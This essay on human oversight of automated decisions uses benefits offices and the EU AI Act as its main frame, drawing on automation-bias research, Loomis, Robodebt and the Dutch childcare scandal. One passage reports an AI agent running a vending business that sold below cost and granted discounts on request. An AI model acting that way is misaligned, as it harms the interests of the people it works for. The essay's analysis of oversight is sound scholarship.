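Some studies examine automation bias, which can produce two kinds of error. An official makes an omission error if she never looks into a payment because the software did not flag it. She makes a commission error if she signs a refusal the software recommended even though payslips on her desk contradict it. In other studies, people rejected accurate advice and accepted inaccurate advice because they could not tell which was which. Green also cites evidence from real use. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations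 to release defendants before trial, and were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

The London officers trusted their system too much, but the judges often departed from theirs, so people do not always defer to machines. Green argues that people tend to follow and override them at the wrong times. The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the police evidence, because a judge who detains a low-risk defendant may have weighed something the score omits, and nobody can observe whether that defendant would have returned to court. The racial difference in judges' decisions about defendants with equal scores is harder to justify.

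### Why checking can be harder than doing

Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation of these failures in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. She argued that automation can leave operators who watch an automatic process and take over when something goes wrong with a harder job than the one it took away.

Overseers miss mistakes partly because their attention lapses. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

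Overseers may also lack the skill to correct mistakes. Operators who stop controlling a process by hand get worse at it, and they forget knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which takes up her argument, adds that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for.

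Bainbridge's most serious irony is that designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. She called this an impossible task. The computer can consider more factors, and faster, than the operator can, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and has no good basis for doing so if the designers automated the decision because human judgment was inadequate.

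These problems do not all apply equally to a benefits office. An official on the loop, watching a dashboard while the software sends letters, has much the same trouble paying attention as a plant operator. An official in the loop has to act on every file, which keeps her occupied, but she may still stop looking for mistakes if she almost never finds one. Both will lose skill, and the problem will be worse for recruits who have never worked out a claimant's income themselves. The third irony applies less here. The city bought its software to get the work done faster, not because people can't add up three months of income, and an official with the payslips can still check the sum.

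### People and AI together in 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 separate results. The experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the official does in the benefits office.

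They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. It allows comparisons between studies that used different measures. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). When the AI was better than the people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54), but the combination did better than either alone when the people were better (*g* = 0.46).

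One set of experiments in the analysis shows the split clearly because the researchers changed only the task, keeping the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

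For every hundred hotel reviews, the AI alone made 27 mistakes and people working with the AI made 31, so people introduced four more mistakes than they corrected. On the bird task, mistakes fell from 27 to 10, so people corrected 17 more than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. This hypothesis fits Bainbridge's concern about skill.

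Both sides of the argument about oversight can use these results. Adding a human reviewer often makes decisions less accurate than leaving them to the AI, which matters if the alternative is full automation. A legislature that has ruled out full automation would instead compare the combination with an unaided person, and the AI usually helps that person. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference on average, and neither did displaying its confidence. This casts doubt on the AI Act's assumption that overseers do better if they can interpret the system's output.

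The results varied greatly between experiments, and the analysis explains only part of the variation. Many participants were students or online workers with no experience of the task. The analysis also measures performance only on the outcomes researchers chose to score, so it does not cover whether the people affected by a decision receive a hearing or an honest reason for it.

### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory adviser

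A larger experiment tested the kind of people the AI Act is aimed at. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They ran this part of the study in summer 2023, just after the period the meta-analysis covers.

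The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and also decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. They used the results to train two AI advisers. The "generic" one took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" one ignored both characteristics. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. A third had no AI, a third had the fair adviser and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

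The professionals followed the two advisers equally often, although the team had warned those using the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They followed neither very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Instead, they earned no more with an adviser than without one.

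The advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair adviser treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic adviser discriminated against women. The generic adviser also led professionals to discriminate against Italian applicants. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with either adviser as without one.

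Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that oversight did not prevent the generic AI from causing discrimination. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) goes further in its summary of the study, suggesting that oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The experiment compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, so it does not establish that oversight is worse than full automation. The professionals followed the generic adviser so loosely that they probably passed on less of its bias than the software would have produced by itself, but they also reduced the effect of the fair advice.

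The sums of money were small, and adding numbers for five minutes is not much like doing a job. The interviews are informative about real workplaces, though only 13 professionals took part. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

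### Selective adherence

The professionals in that study showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good. Overseers can also accept advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for this in the Netherlands by giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

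Participants were no more willing to follow the algorithm than the expert, and so showed no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm again made no significant difference.

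They then repeated the design with civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The repeat took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, overseers can learn to resist this bias, but these officials did so only after a national scandal, and the effect may fade.

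The AI Act names only automation bias. It does not mention the danger that overseers will ignore good advice, or believe bad advice about people they already distrust. A warning against over-reliance might have helped the police in London, but it could have led the professionals in the Commission's experiment to make worse decisions, since they were already ignoring good advice. Such a warning also gives a prejudiced overseer no reason to examine her prejudice. Corrêa and colleagues note that the anomalies overseers must respond to under Article 14 could include unfair outputs. On that reading, the article covers discrimination by the software but not discrimination that the overseer adds.

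Laux and Ruschemeier have a different objection, about who must address automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias also depends on working conditions, which deployers control. They want the Act's technical standards to draw on current research about how people work with AI, and both providers and deployers to be held accountable.

### Child welfare staff who overrode wrong scores

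The strongest evidence in favour of overseers comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where a software fault created something close to a natural experiment. Since August 2016, the county's screening tool has shown staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the tool marks the call for "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

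After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation left out parts of some families' histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including the period before the tool was launched.

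Staff took the tool into account when choosing which calls to investigate. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but among calls that the correctly calculated score would have marked as mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only around 30% of the rest. The two rates would have been the same if staff had considered only the displayed score. Social workers went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range, which suggests that staff had good reasons for their decisions.

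Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had marked as mandatory by mistake, only somewhat lower than the 66% for all calls it displayed as mandatory. This may have been because staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a high score but not a low one. They may also have thought it worse to miss an abused child than to make an unnecessary visit. The study cannot separate these explanations, but both matter for the benefits office. An official who can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a justification to reverse it will probably let more wrongful refusals through.

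The study is also limited because it defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the model would have produced with the right data. Staff could often tell when the software had overlooked part of a family's history, but it is harder to tell when a correctly calculated score is misleading about a particular family. Many of the errors were also small.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past events, so they could not vary the working conditions. But they examined real decisions by experienced staff who knew that a child's safety might be at stake, and most laboratory studies have nothing comparable. Green mentions the result in a single clause, as an exception to the pattern he finds elsewhere. It deserves more weight because it suggests what an overseer needs to succeed.

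### Conditions that help an overseer

The hotline staff could check the score against other information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the history that the software had missed. An official in the benefits office who sees only an income total has nothing to compare it with. Other records don't help, though, if they repeat the mistake. In the housing claimant's case, the tax data would confirm the software's figure, but her payslips would not.

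*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how such a check could fail in Dutch welfare offices, where caseworkers have the final say over the output of a program called Avola. In a hypothetical scenario, an automatic comparison with government databases gives a wrong result because the data are out of date. The caseworker, who regards the program as neutral and objective, does not notice the error and refuses an eligible person. The published assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights contains no error figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often such mistakes happen.

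Time matters because looking at other evidence takes longer than reading a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complicated tasks and time pressure made people rely more on automated advice. They believe that having time to examine the records helped the hotline staff. Neither they nor the Commission's team tested how much time is enough.

Training helps less than legislators might hope. According to Green, it can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the system. Bainbridge argued that without practical exercises, operators would understand and remember little of what they learned in a classroom. The hotline staff had made these decisions before the score existed, which is better preparation than a course. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined later would do as well, but their data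 do not show this. The question will matter more as offices lose the staff who remember working without software.

Practice teaches people little unless they find out whether they were right, and many overseers never do. The professionals in the Commission's study complained about this. In the benefits office, if a wrongly refused claimant does not appeal, the official who approved the refusal has no reason to think she made a mistake and could approve more refusals on the same grounds.

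It also helps if people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's result. Green, who is sceptical about most remedies, cites experiments in which this improved the results of people working with algorithms. An official who has already worked out that the claimant is below the income limit will notice if the software refuses the claim on income grounds. If she sees the refusal first, she may look only for figures that support it.

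However, an official who assesses every claim before looking at the software's recommendation does most of a caseworker's job, so the office saves little of her time, which is the usual reason for automating. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. An office might ask for independent assessments only in certain cases, such as claims just above the limit, but it would then need to know where mistakes are likely.

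Even a good reviewer can correct only the cases that reach her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point about AI in public services, drawing on an exploratory experiment with one model and one task that did not test reviewers. If software sends officials only the cases it marks as uncertain, they will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The redundancy payment could easily be one of these, since the tax record is clear and the calculation is correct.

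Another approach is to have the machine check the human's decision. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) considers a system for American food assistance in which a caseworker first decides the claim. A language model then reads the file and flags possible errors for staff to review before payment. The caseworker decides without seeing the model's judgment, and the reviewer gets a specific problem to investigate instead of a general instruction to be careful. Both features fit the evidence on what helps people correct mistakes. But the study is a simulation that assumes staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. If they corrected only 40%, the same reviews would fix half as many errors. Measuring the true rate would require an experiment with actual caseworkers.

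### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

Suppose an official can tell a correct refusal from a wrong one nine times out of ten, and reverses every refusal she believes is wrong. If 200 of the software's 1,000 refusals are wrong, she corrects 180 of them but also reverses 80 of the 800 correct ones. Her work is still useful, because it reduces the number of errors from 200 to 100.

Suppose the city then buys better software that makes ten mistakes in 1,000 refusals. The same official corrects nine of them and wrongly reverses 99 of the 990 correct refusals. Her review raises the number of errors from ten to 100, although she is as accurate as before.

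In general, let *a* be the share of refusals she judges correctly and *e* the share the software gets wrong, and assume she is equally good at recognising right and wrong refusals. She then corrects a share *a* × *e* of all refusals and wrongly reverses a share (1 − *a*) × (1 − *e*). Her corrections outnumber her new mistakes only if *a* is greater than 1 − *e*, which means she must be more accurate than the software. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern with the hotel reviews and the birds.

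An official does not have to act on every doubt, though. If she reverses a refusal only when she has strong evidence, such as a letter from a former employer, she can improve on the decisions of even very accurate software. She may be worse than the software at assessing incomes in general and still have information about a particular claimant that the software lacks. Whether she improves decisions depends on what extra information she has and whether she can resist overriding the software without it.

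The same problem would arise in medicine if a hospital's diagnostic system were more accurate than the physicians checking its diagnoses. The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected suggest that, on average, a physician using the system would do better than a physician alone but worse than the system alone.

If a diagnostic system is more accurate than a physician and she replaces its diagnosis with her own whenever they disagree, the final diagnoses will be only as accurate as hers. But because she sees the patient, she could still notice that somebody had entered the wrong symptoms or that the patient would refuse the recommended treatment, without being better than the system at diagnosis.

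### When the system acts before anyone can review it

In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in such an accident. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its human operator to stop paying attention, when it alerted her to take over 0.2 seconds before the collision. No training would have enabled her to react in that time.

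Bainbridge had considered failures of this kind. She wrote that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When a failure develops more slowly, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised on a simulator. If a person has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

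AI agents raise the same difficulty in office work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that pursue complex goals by acting independently, with only limited human oversight. Its main example is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suitable suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month the business had lost money. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

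No single output caused the loss. A manager who approved each sale separately might have thought every discount reasonable and noticed the problem only in the monthly accounts. Checking an agent therefore involves judging where a long series of actions leads, as well as whether each action is acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems intended to operate largely without people.

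Imagine that the benefits office replaces its software with an agent that gathers records, corrects entries, recalculates awards and sends letters to 10,000 claimants overnight. An official who spent five minutes on each case would need about 20 working weeks to review one night's work. She could stop the agent, but only if she knew that something was wrong, and stopping it would not recall the letters. She could review a sample the next morning and reverse any mistakes she found. That would work reasonably well for an underpayment of a few pounds, but less well for a tenant whose landlord had been waiting for the money. The office could instead make the agent hold every refusal until an official had examined it. Refusals would then go out only as fast as officials could read the files, and the office would lose much of the speed it had bought the agent to gain.

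## How oversight can draw attention away from substantive harm

Suppose the benefits office gives skilled officials the payslips and plenty of time, and they correct every wrongful refusal they review. They would still have no say in whether the city automates these decisions, which payments count as income, or whether some groups of claimants lose out more often than others. Critics of human oversight, including Koulu and Green, worry that requiring it leads lawmakers and the public to neglect such questions.

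Their criticism combines three claims:

- *Timing.* Overseers react to a system's outputs after other people have settled its purpose, data and rules.
- *Scale.* Someone who reviews one case at a time cannot see a harm that appears only across many cases.
- *Legitimation.* The promise of a human reviewer makes a doubtful system acceptable and ends the inquiry into whether to use it.

It is harder to establish how having an overseer affects the behaviour of legislators, judges and voters, which is the concern about legitimation, than to establish what overseers can do, which is the concern about timing and scale.

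### Process, outcome and personalised prediction

Legal scholar Karen Yeung's chapter *Why worry about decision-making by machine?* (2019), in Yeung and Lodge's *Algorithmic Regulation*, divides concerns about automated decisions into those about the decision process, those about its outcomes, and those about the use of predictions to personalise services. This division helps to identify which concerns an overseer can address. Process concerns include the lack of a human who can take responsibility, the lack of a chance to take part or object, missing reasons, and dehumanised treatment. Outcome concerns include wrong and discriminatory decisions. Koulu gives mass surveillance and attempts to modify people's behaviour as the main risks of personalised prediction.

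| Concern | Example in the benefits office | What an official who reviews single refusals can do |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Nobody listens to the claimant or explains the refusal | Hear her and give reasons |
| Outcome | The software counts redundancy payments as regular income | Correct a refusal if she sees the payslips |
| Personalised prediction | The software predicts who might overclaim and asks those people for extra documents | Nothing, unless a refusal follows |

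Human oversight addresses process concerns most directly. It can reduce wrong outcomes one at a time, but it may miss personalised prediction entirely. A claimant who gives up because the office keeps asking for more documents never receives a refusal, so the official who reviews refusals never sees her file. Oversight also addresses process concerns only in part. Yeung includes unlawful or discriminatory input data among them, and the reviewing official did not choose the data.

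### Timing: what other people settle before the first case

Before the housing claimant applied, somebody had decided that the software should look mainly for ineligible claims, take incomes from tax records and treat every payment in those records as regular income. An official can reverse the decision to refuse this claimant, but the next claimant who receives a redundancy payment will be refused for the same reason.

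Koulu's study of three EU policy texts from 2018 and 2019 suggests one reason lawmakers might focus on the official and overlook the earlier choices. Koulu found that the texts presented technology itself as the source of risk. They describe AI systems that "display intelligent behavior" and AI technologies that "require data to improve their performance", but hardly mention the developers who collect the data or the organisations that buy the systems. People appear mostly in the abstract, as the human who is in control or whose autonomy is under threat. If the danger comes from the machine, the obvious remedy is to put a person in charge of it, usually whoever works closest to it.

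The Commission's 2018 strategy also considered a narrow range of legal remedies: product liability, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property. Koulu points out that it left out competition, tax and administrative law, although these can influence which systems companies build and how authorities use them.

Her reading of the language is persuasive, but the texts covered early decisions more than she suggests. The Expert Group's guidelines, which she quotes, defined a "human on the loop" unusually broadly, to include someone who can intervene during a system's design. Under the guidelines, a "human in command" was also meant to consider a system's wider social effects, and systems that people could oversee less were to have more testing and stricter governance. Article 14 of the AI Act kept little of this. It gives the overseer no part in designing the system or in deciding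 whether to buy it.

In her second article, Koulu observes that EU policy concentrated on assessing risks before deployment, with human oversight as the main safeguard afterwards, and worries that people harmed by a system would have too few remedies. On that account, oversight comes late because other measures are meant to come first. Appeals also come after the event and still serve a purpose. Lateness can limit what an overseer achieves, but it is a flaw in the law only if the law provides too little scrutiny beforehand.

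### Scale: harms spread across many files

Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply for housing support in a year, 500 of whom have recently lost their jobs. The software wrongly refuses 100 of those 500, because of their redundancy payments, and 190 of the other 9,500. Ten officials divide the reviews of refusals between them, so each sees less than one of the 100 redundancy cases a month. To any one official, these could easily look like isolated mistakes. An analyst who compared the two groups would find that the software wrongly refused 20% of the people who had recently lost their jobs and 2% of everyone else.

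Now suppose the officials catch half of the wrongful refusals. That leaves 50 recently redundant people (10% of their group) and 95 others (1% of theirs) unpaid. The review has helped 145 people, but those who lost their jobs are still ten times as likely as the others to go without money they are owed. Only a change to the income rule would remove this difference.

According to Koulu, Yeung thinks the effects of automation extend beyond groups of claimants and accumulate across society and over generations. Yeung also thinks legal doctrines about individual rights struggle to capture these effects. An official handling a single refusal can't assess whether people are becoming more reluctant to claim benefits at all.

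The problem of scale also affects decisions that people make without software. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, reports that some American adjudicators of disability claims grant benefits 10% of the time and others 90%. An adjudicator at either extreme could think each of her decisions was reasonable. The Social Security Administration responded partly with software, including a tool that checks draft decisions for errors.

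Engstrom agrees with the critics that individual challenges to benefits decisions do "little to fix systemic problems". He adds that although algorithms can be biased at scale, they are also "perfectible at scale". Correcting how the software treats redundancy payments would help every later claimant, whereas retraining ten officials might change the habits of only some of them. The risk of bias at scale is therefore a strong reason to have someone count results across cases, but not a reason to prefer decisions made entirely by people.

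### Legitimation: *State v. Loomis*

In his version of the legitimation claim, Green argues that officials who would not use a system without frequent human overrides should improve it, or stop using it if they can't improve it enough. He says that promising human overrides gives them a "false sense of security" and lets them keep using the system without improving it. He mentions Austria's public employment service, which praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for jobseekers but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

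His main example is the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending on every scale. It also warned that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

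Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process. He could not check how Northpointe calculated them, because the company treated its method as a trade secret. They described groups of offenders rather than him, and they took gender into account. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices unanimously upheld his sentence. The majority reasoned as follows:

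1. A score can give a judge more complete information, for example about which offenders could safely avoid prison or what supervision they need.
2. There are serious doubts about the tool. Its method is secret, it identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, and some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population, and its makers had not developed it for sentencing.
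3. Judges may therefore consider a score, but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It must not be the "determinative" factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.
4. Every report that includes a score must list these limits and doubts.
5. Loomis's judge had not seen the full list, but he later stated that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score. The score had therefore not violated Loomis's rights.

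Green finds two conflicts in this reasoning. One is that judges are supposed to value the score as information while remembering that it may be inaccurate and biased. People often have to use imperfect evidence, so this conflict seems manageable if a judge knows roughly how imperfect the evidence is. But the warnings give no error rate for Wisconsin, because nobody had measured one.

The more serious conflict is over whether the score may influence the sentence. The court hoped the score would improve sentencing, which it can do only by changing some sentences. But the court defended its use in this case on the ground that the judge would have passed the same sentence without it. If that had to be true in every case, there would be no reason to use the score.

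Whether this is a contradiction depends on what "determinative" means. Suppose a judge cannot decide whether an offender on probation should report weekly or monthly, and a high score persuades her to choose weekly. The score is only one of her reasons, but without it she would have chosen monthly. If the court meant only that a score must not be the sole or main reason, she has used it properly and there is no contradiction. But if it meant that a score must never change a decision, she has broken the rule and the score is useless. The opinion supports the first reading by allowing scores to inform the conditions of supervision. However, the only use the court examined did not change the decision, so the opinion gives judges little guidance on how much a score may influence them. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely"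 on it. That leaves the same gap, because a score that a judge only considers can still change her decision.

Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, provided some of the best evidence for the legitimation claim. She wrote that the court had repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. It had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The majority said it could not evaluate the research on the tool's reliability. It still let trial judges use the tool if they did so carefully, although they had no better access to its workings. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the scores were accurate and fair enough to put before a judge, and whether an algorithm should alter a sentence at all.

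The court expected the list of warnings to change as new research appeared, and it noted that there was no Wisconsin study. But it did not require such a study as a condition of using the scores, so the state could keep using them without one as long as each report included a warning that none existed.

Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, publicised the judgment on its page *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* under the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". Although the page quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limitations, the heading shows how a vendor can present conditional approval as an endorsement. It is not evidence that any court adopted the tool as a result.

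### Robodebt: an unlawful calculation

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful welfare debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

The central fault was the way the department's system estimated income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. Where the department had no better information, the system divided the total by 26 and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight.

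A student might receive benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then work for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It sends her a demand for A$5,850, although she owes nothing because she had no earnings in those fortnights.

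The Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme found that income averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) summarises. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" without other evidence. A reviewer instructed to accept the average could therefore have found the arithmetic correct and confirmed a debt that did not exist.

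Someone with time to obtain payslips could have done much better. ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that Robodebt automated existing procedures and removed people from them, so that the department could raise as many cases in a week as it had previously raised in a year. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016. The Commission regarded "removing the human element" as a key factor in the harm, in a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. In the same article, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

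That reading is fair if the human is a caseworker who collects evidence about each fortnight, but mistaken if she is an overseer who approves averages, because she would have added only a signature. The notices also did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, according to UTS (2023), so many recipients could not tell what evidence they needed to challenge it.

Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, notes the Commission's finding that Robodebt was known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law. This supports the timing claim, because the decisive time to ask whether the scheme was legal was before anyone received a notice.

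The Robodebt case also partly supports the claim about scale. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard individual challenges, set aside debts based on averaging in some cases. The department did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in the outline of its report, lists the tribunal, government lawyers, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner's office among the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme. A class action was more effective than the individual cases. After it settled in 2020, the government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

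But the case gives little support to the legitimation claim. According to *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023), the scheme's selling point was billions of dollars in savings from finding fraud and overpayments. The government did not win acceptance for it by promising that humans would review the debts, and leaving humans out did not make ministers look harder at whether the calculation was lawful.

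The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) cover far more than human review, and none would require a person to approve every automated decision. One would provide a clear way to seek review, plain explanations, and published rules that independent experts can examine. Others would require proposals for new policies to state whether they need a change in the law, create a body to audit automated decisions, and bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention.

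### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: reviewers without reasons

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly.

A reviewer could ask parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, and might well find something missing, but she had not chosen the rule that determined the consequences. The authority read the law as "all or nothing", so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the required contribution could lose the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family received €9,000 and should have paid €1,000 towards childcare itself, but could prove payments of only €800. The reviewer would be right about the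 missing €200, and the family would have to repay the full €9,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019, so appealing to a human judge did not help either.

The model had another fault that reviewers could not detect from an individual file. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was discriminatory. A reviewer who found a mistake in a foreign parent's application would not know that the model had not flagged a Dutch parent with the same mistake. This is the strongest support for the scale claim, because even if reviewers had assessed every flagged file correctly, the selection of people to investigate would still have been discriminatory.

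The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. It concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law and criticised the legislature and administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

Software played a smaller part in the scandal than Engstrom suggests in describing it as the story of an automated system that wrongly accused 20,000 families. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because the parents used a childcare agency under suspicion, without properly assessing each family. In those cases, more individual attention would have protected people. The harsh repayment rule came from how people interpreted a statute, and it would have done damage whether people or software had selected the files.

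The case does not settle whether human review made the model seem legitimate. Having reviewers may have reassured managers that the model was only a first filter. But the findings against the legislature and the courts are about how strictly they treated parents, not whether the reviewers had given them false confidence in the model.

### What the AI Act requires besides oversight

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires other safeguards besides human oversight. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Article 10 sets standards for data, including checks for bias that could lead to discrimination, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III.

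This is a good answer to the claim that the Act ignores early decisions. It would also have been relevant in the Dutch case, since benefits software counts as high-risk. Anyone seriously checking the data and the effects on fundamental rights should have asked about nationality.

The reply works less well for Robodebt. Sun, who thought the report called for a human in the loop, also observed that the scheme was not technically an AI system. The Act's duties might never have applied to a similar scheme in Europe, because dividing by 26 requires no machine learning. A law aimed at advanced systems can therefore miss the simple ones that do the most harm. Engstrom notes that many of the American scandals likewise involved hard-coded rules that could be printed on paper.

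Even where these duties apply, they require organisations to consider substantive questions early but leave most of the answers to them. The provider of benefits software largely decides for itself which remaining risks are acceptable and what accuracy is appropriate, and it normally checks its own compliance. The city must assess the effects on rights, but the Act sets no limit on how many eligible people the software may wrongly refuse.

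### Overseers who report patterns

Overseers can also help uncover problems across many cases. An official who notices a third misclassified redundancy payment could tell a manager, who could ask the provider to change the software. Article 26 of the AI Act supports this by requiring deployers to monitor their systems and report risks.

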